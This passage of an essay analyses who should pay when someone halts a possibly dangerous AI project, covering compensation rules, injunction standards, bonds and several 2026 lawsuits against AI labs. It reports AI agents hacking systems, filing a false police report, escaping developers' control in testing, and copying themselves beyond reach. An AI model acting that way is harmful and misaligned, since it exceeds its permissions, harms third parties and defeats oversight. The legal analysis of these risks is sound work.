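Most people are somewhere in between. Consider someone who minds losing a unit five times as much as they mind a stranger losing one. If *p* is the risk, disabling the project saves others an expected 5,000p units and costs them 100, of which the actor repays 100 × (1 − p) on average. Their net gain is 4,900p. The actor counts the expected repayment five times, as 500 × (1 − p). The gain is larger only if the risk is above about 9%, so having to pay raises this person's threshold for acting from 2% to 9%.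 Anyone who thinks emergency acts should do at least five times as much good as harm may be happy with that, since their standard already requires a risk of 10%.

Having to pay for false alarms also gives the actor a good reason to check. On the earlier figures, a week of conclusive enquiries was worth 80 units because it would prevent the false alarms, and an actor who has to pay for them would save exactly that amount. But the actor pays nothing for being too late, so they may go on checking long after they should have acted.

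A court could instead make actors pay only if their belief was unreasonable. An actor whose evidence supported a 20% risk would owe nothing, while one whose evidence supported only a 1% risk would face an expected bill of 99 units. This rule would deter bad decisions without deterring good ones, but the owners and users would get no compensation when a reasonable belief turned out to be wrong.

The simplest rule leaves the loss with the target. Teaching notes from Saarland University give this as the default in German law, where a loss stays with whoever suffered it unless there is a reason to move it. The rule gives developers a good reason to publish reassuring results and let outsiders inspect their projects, since they lose 70 units in each false alarm. They might also spend the money on guards and secrecy. Users can do neither, and an actor who doesn't care what happens to them has no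 reason to be careful.

A rule could require a developer that caused the false appearance of an emergency to bear its own loss of 70 units and compensate its users and staff for the other 30. That seems fair if the developer faked alarming results to impress investors. But the rule would have to exempt honest warnings, or developers would keep quiet. Often the developer won't have caused the appearance, and then somebody else has to pay.

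The public is the natural payer, because it expected to gain 1,000 units. But if a public fund always paid, neither actors nor developers would have much reason to prevent false alarms. A developer might even welcome one. Suppose investors value a project at 70 units, but its managers know it is failing and is worth only 20. If the project were disabled and the fund paid the investors' valuation, the developer would gain 50 units. So the fund should check valuations carefully and recover its money from careless actors and from developers that faked the danger.

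| Who pays | Actor's expected bill if the evidence supports 20% | Actor's expected bill if it supports 1% | What a false alarm costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, whenever the danger was unreal | 80 | 99 | 0 |
| Actor, only if the belief was also unreasonable | 0 | 99 | 70 after a careful mistake, otherwise 0 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Developer, if it faked the danger | 0 | 0 | 100 |
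| Public, with recovery from careless actors | 0 | 99 | 0 |

On these figures, the public fund looks best for cases where the developer did nothing misleading, because it compensates the victims without ruining a careful actor. But the actor had no authority. New York paid for buildings that its mayor ordered destroyed, which is very different from promising to pay for whatever a worried citizen decides to destroy. A government could reduce this problem by modelling the fund on schemes that compensate victims of crime, which people don't take as approval of the crimes.

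Borders also make compensation harder. If the benefit is spread evenly over the world, a country with 4% of the world's people can expect 40 of the 1,000 units. Its taxpayers would lose by paying the whole 100, while everyone else would benefit greatly. A government that could easily afford to pay may also refuse, as the United States did when the owners of al-Shifa sought compensation.

### When money runs out or proof does

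If an actor with savings of 5 units owes 100, the victims would get 5 at most, and the actor's expected payment would be 4 units instead of 80. A court can require security from whoever asks it to halt a project before it issues the order, but nobody can collect a deposit from a person who acts alone.

A rival company could pay the compensation and might be willing to. If delaying a competitor is worth 90 units to it and the expected compensation is 80, disabling the competitor's project is profitable. This is a reason to keep criminal penalties as well as compensation. It also supports Christie's objection to the idea that private people may use up other people's property over their protests as long as they are willing to pay for it.

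Developers may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A company worth 500 units can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm, and no court may survive to order compensation. So victims might recover all their losses from a rich actor who intervened on a false alarm, but they could recover only a small part of their losses if everyone ignored a true one. If people considered only the damages they expected to pay, they would take too many risks with AI and intervene too rarely.

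Some losses can't be compensated with any amount of money. If shutting down the project disables a medical service and a patient dies, the payment goes to the family, as it did in Ashley's case. An actor who assumes money can repair every loss will underestimate the harm of acting.

The people who stood to benefit are just as hard to collect from. If 1,000 units of benefit are spread evenly over eight billion people, eight million people share each unit. No one will sue eight million people for their shares, and if the catastrophe was decades away, some of those who would have benefited aren't born yet. Only a government could realistically raise the money. It could borrow now and leave later taxpayers to repay part of the debt, which is fair enough if they are the people the actor was trying to protect.

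The hardest disputes to settle are about whether the danger was real, because the shutdown may have destroyed the best evidence. A court could avoid the question by making payment proportional to the probability that the project was harmless. If there was a 20% chance that the danger was real, the actor or the fund would pay 80 units every time. The expected bill is the same as before, and nobody has to prove what would have happened. But the two sides would still fight over the 20%, and an actor who had saved the world would owe 80 units, which is a further reason to have the public pay.

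It would help to deal with the users and staff separately. They had no part in creating any danger, so, like the hospital with the server, they have a good claim to their 30 units whether the alarm was true or false. A fund could pay them at once. Only compensation for the developer's own 70 units would then depend on whether the project was dangerous. If nobody could improve on the original estimate, the developer would get 80% of that amount, or 56 units.

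## Asking a court to halt development

The actor in the example could also ask a judge for an interim injunction to stop the run. This is a court order that requires someone to do something, or to stop doing it, until the court has decided the case. The judge can grant it without first deciding who is right, and can make the claimant promise beforehand to pay compensation if the order proves to be a mistake.

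### What the judge has to believe

The claimant files a lawsuit and then a motion for an order before trial. Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), claimants in American federal courts must show that they will probably win at trial and will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. English judges, following *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), require only a serious question to try on the merits, then consider whether money could make up for either side's losses and where the balance of convenience lies.

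The American judge Richard Posner turned the balancing into a formula in 1986. Let P be the probability that the claimant will win at trial, H1 the harm if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H2 the harm if the judge wrongly grants it. The judge should grant it when

P × H1 > (1 − P) × H2

Suppose the judge accepts the actor's figures, and halting the run until trial has the same effects as disabling it. Wrongly refusing the order causes an expected loss of 1,000 units and wrongly granting it causes a loss of 100, so the judge should grant it if the actor has more than about a 9% chance of winning. In the baseless false alarm, where the evidence supports a risk of only one in a thousand, wrongly refusing causes an expected loss of 5 units, so the actor would need a 95% chance.

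Federal courts apply a stricter test than the formula. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict naval sonar that might injure whales, and the Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. A 20% chance of catastrophe isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense. The actor could reply that exposure to a 20% risk is itself the harm, but a judge might not accept that.

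State courts don't have to follow *Winter*. California courts use a sliding scale on which severe harm can make up for a weaker case, as long as the claimant has some possibility of winning. This test is much closer to Posner's formula than the *Winter* test is, so California courts are probably a better place to bring a claim about an unlikely but enormous catastrophe.

### Security

Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a claimant who wants an interim injunction to give security "in an amount that the court considers proper" to cover the losses of any party later found to have been wrongfully restrained. The security is usually a bond from an insurer. Section 529 of California's Code of Civil Procedure similarly requires an undertaking to pay the defendant's damages up to a stated amount.

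Nintendo once had to pay on such a bond. In 1990 it obtained an injunction against Galoob, a toy company whose Game Genie let players alter Nintendo's games. A year later the court found no infringement, and Galoob collected the entire $15 million bond. In federal courts, a company in Galoob's position normally can't recover more than the bond, even if its losses were greater.

In England, the claimant gives the court an "undertaking in damages", a promise to pay whatever compensation the court later thinks the claimant should pay. The amount normally has no limit, and a judge can extend the promise to cover losses suffered by people outside the case, such as the users of an AI project. The American rules protect only the parties.

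Federal appeal courts treat a defendant as "wrongfully" restrained if it had a right all along to do what the order stopped. So if the trial shows that no law forbade the run, the developer can recover its losses even if the run would have killed everyone. But if running a 20% risk was unlawful, it recovers nothing, even for a run that would have been harmless.

The judge therefore grants the order on the evidence available at the time, and the payment depends on a fuller hearing about the parties' legal rights. The parties may not have to prove whether a catastrophe was coming. This makes the dispute easier to settle than one about a private shutdown, but it won't satisfy an owner who thinks payment should depend on whether the project was harmless.

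### Claimants who pay little or nothing

Rule 65(c) exempts the federal government from posting a bond, and section 529 exempts public bodies in California. Florida's rule lets a judge waive the bond when the state is the claimant. English courts usually excuse the Crown when it is enforcing the law, and in 2013 the UK Supreme Court took the same approach to a financial regulator. The usual argument is that officials with a duty to enforce the law shouldn't hold back for fear of having to pay damages.

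Public-interest groups have no general exemption from posting a bond, but judges often set a low one. In *Friends of the Earth v. Brinegar* (1975), a US federal appeals court cut the bond for halting an airport expansion from $4.5 million to $1,000. Under English rules for environmental cases, judges should avoid terms that would make the claim prohibitively expensive.

Suppose again that a mistaken halt costs the developer 70 units and its users and staff 30. The table shows who is left with the loss if the court later finds that the claimant wasn't entitled to the order, assuming the claimant can pay.

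| Security | Claimant pays | Developer's remaining loss | Users' and staff's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bond covering all the developer's losses | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| American bond of 1 unit | 1 | 69 | 30 |
| None, because the claimant is a government | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Unlimited English undertaking that covers outsiders | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A claimant with nothing at stake has less reason to be careful, but requiring security for the developer's full losses would keep almost everyone out of court. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. If a halt cost the company even a thousandth of that, the claimant would have to put up $852 million.

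The developer gives no security for the catastrophe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a November share-offering document in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That is a decent argument for a low bond, because it seems excessive to make the plaintiff insure fully against a loss of 70 units when the developer can't insure against a loss of 10,000.

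### Florida's motion

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of young children's data, and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting how safe the product is.

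The evidence of danger consists mostly of incidents. Besides the Hugging Face breach, the motion cites an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack American government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian portal for health statistics. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, adds that some of this happened without OpenAI's knowledge. These incidents show a company losing control of its systems, which is a good reason for outside supervision. They fall far short of establishing a particular probability of catastrophe, but a judge who thinks further break-ins are harm enough doesn't need one to grant the motion.

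Florida also relies on OpenAI's own calls for regulation, writing in its motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The argument is clever but not quite fair, because a company can want the government to slow down every developer without wanting a county judge to stop only that company.

The parts of the lawsuit about children and advertising may well be easier to win. Its consumer-protection claims fit a complaint about calling ChatGPT safe much better than a complaint about training a model that nobody has bought yet. OpenAI can also object that a Florida court would be controlling work done in another state, since the Florida Attorney General's original complaint places the company's main office in San Francisco.

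If the judge grants the order without a bond and the order proves wrong, OpenAI and its users will bear the loss. Under Florida's rule, a judge can't require a bond for an order issued solely to prevent physical injury or abuse, but this motion covers too much else to qualify.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November. By then, OpenAI had said that it paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. Florida may therefore have got much of what it wanted without an order. Because the pause is voluntary, no bond covers OpenAI's losses, but OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes.

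### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco's state court, as Nagle (2026) reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*. According to Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the plaintiffs want an order banning the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

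Suing five companies at once partly answers the objection that halting one project only helps its rivals. It doesn't help with developers in China.

The complaint opens with incidents like Florida's, including a false report that an AI agent made to the Philadelphia police. It then cites the defendants' own forecasts, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a roughly 25% chance things go "really, really badly". American courts generally let a claimant use a defendant's own statements against it, so the companies can't simply dismiss these as hearsay. But Amodei was talking about the future of AI in general, and a remark Sam Altman made in 2015 about the end of the world is weak evidence about a model planned for 2027.

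Hetzscholdt thinks that the evidence of control problems is substantial, but that the nonprofits will find it much harder to show that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include deploying systems that hack other people's computers and developing superintelligence at all. The law plainly forbids hacking, but it is much less clear that any law forbids research on superintelligence, so the nonprofits' legal case may be strongest on hacking, which is the smaller danger.

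A private claimant under this law must also have lost money or property because of the practice. People who fear extinction haven't yet lost either. An organisation can sometimes count the money it spent responding to the practice as a loss, even though its case would be about the survival of humanity.

Even a sympathetic judge would need to know what "more capable" means, because companies that break an injunction can be punished for contempt. Judge Eumi Lee's decisions in two federal cases suggest how much such precision matters. In 2025, she denied music publishers an injunction against Anthropic's use of their lyrics for training because their request was too broad and she saw no proof of irreparable harm (Sookman, *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, 2025). In February 2026, she did restrain OpenAI, but only from using the name "cameo" in its video generator (Bloomberg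 Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026).

To halt development before trial, the nonprofits would need to file a motion for an order in addition to their complaint, and section 529 would then require an undertaking from them. California judges may have less freedom than federal ones to set a nominal amount. In *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), a business dispute, an appeal court rejected a $1,000 undertaking because the judge should have estimated the defendant's likely losses. If a judge estimated those losses for five AI companies, the nonprofits could convince the court of the danger and still be unable to afford the undertaking. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case against the companies.

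California doesn't have that problem. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking for an injunction and penalties over the Hugging Face attack. According to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but publicly reported 27. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major lab has.

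One of the main advantages of legal process is that it can obtain information, such as the higher figure, that no outsider acting alone could have obtained by asking. It has limits here too. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents.

### The ruling on extinction testimony

Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit and wanted the AI researcher Stuart Russell to testify about the risks of AI. On 30 April 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, ruled that Russell couldn't discuss extinction or catastrophe in front of the jury. NTD reports that Musk's lawyer protested that "we all could die because of AI", and that the judge replied that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI.

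Musk's claim concerned a charitable trust, so the ruling doesn't mean that courts consider extinction too speculative to discuss. The judge said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had harmed humanity, and Russell also testified at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial over the OpenAI blockade. In the nonprofits' suit, the danger is the subject of the case, and discussing it would not risk distracting jurors because a judge decides unfair-competition claims without a jury.

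Relevance was the judge's main concern, but she also seems to have sorted the risks by how well the evidence supported them. She told Musk's lawyer that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible". Claimants can expect other judges to do the same, and to trust a log of what a model did more than an expert's estimate of what later models might do.

### When the danger is faster than the court

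A temporary halt can be better than either waiting or disabling the project. Suppose a judge stops the run for a month while an expert finds out for certain whether it is dangerous. In the 80% of cases where it is harmless, the judge lifts the order, and the delay causes a loss of 10 units instead of the 100 lost by disabling the project. In the other 20%, the order stays and the expected gain is 4,900 units, as it was with the private enquiries. The average gain is 972 units, against 900 for disabling the project immediately. The actor's own enquiries would have caused no loss in this example, but the run might have begun before they ended.

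A court order also gives the people at the project an alternative to fighting. A guard who knows that the run is harmless must still obey the injunction, and American courts generally don't excuse contempt on the ground that the judge should never have granted the order. But the developer can take its test results to the judge the next morning and ask to have the order lifted. A neutral judge then decides after seeing both sides' evidence, instead of ten worried people each deciding alone.

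All of this depends on getting the order in time. Judges can act within hours, and a federal judge can restrain a defendant for up to 14 days before hearing its side, but only on specific evidence of immediate harm. The cases of 2026 have moved much more slowly. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, and OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Mealey's' *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that Florida called the move an attempt to delay. A federal judge had sent the case back by 10 September, so the parties spent much of the summer arguing about which court should hear it. The September motion was still undecided about six weeks after Florida filed it.

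The final ruling, which settles who pays, can take much longer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused Musk an interim order in March 2025 (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*), and his trial was not under way until April 2026. A developer that needs its money back to survive might fail before that ruling.

Judges could issue smaller orders early, before considering a halt. A court could require a developer to give 30 days' notice of any very large training run, preserve its test results and give an independent expert access. Such an order would cost the developer little, so even a nonprofit could afford the security required of a plaintiff, and the judge wouldn't have to find that a catastrophe was likely. If the test results then looked bad, the plaintiff would still have time to ask for a halt.

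Notice doesn't help if the danger appears halfway through a run, or if the developer never realises the run is large enough to report. And once a system has copied itself beyond its developer's control, the developer can fully obey a court order to halt while the copies keep running.
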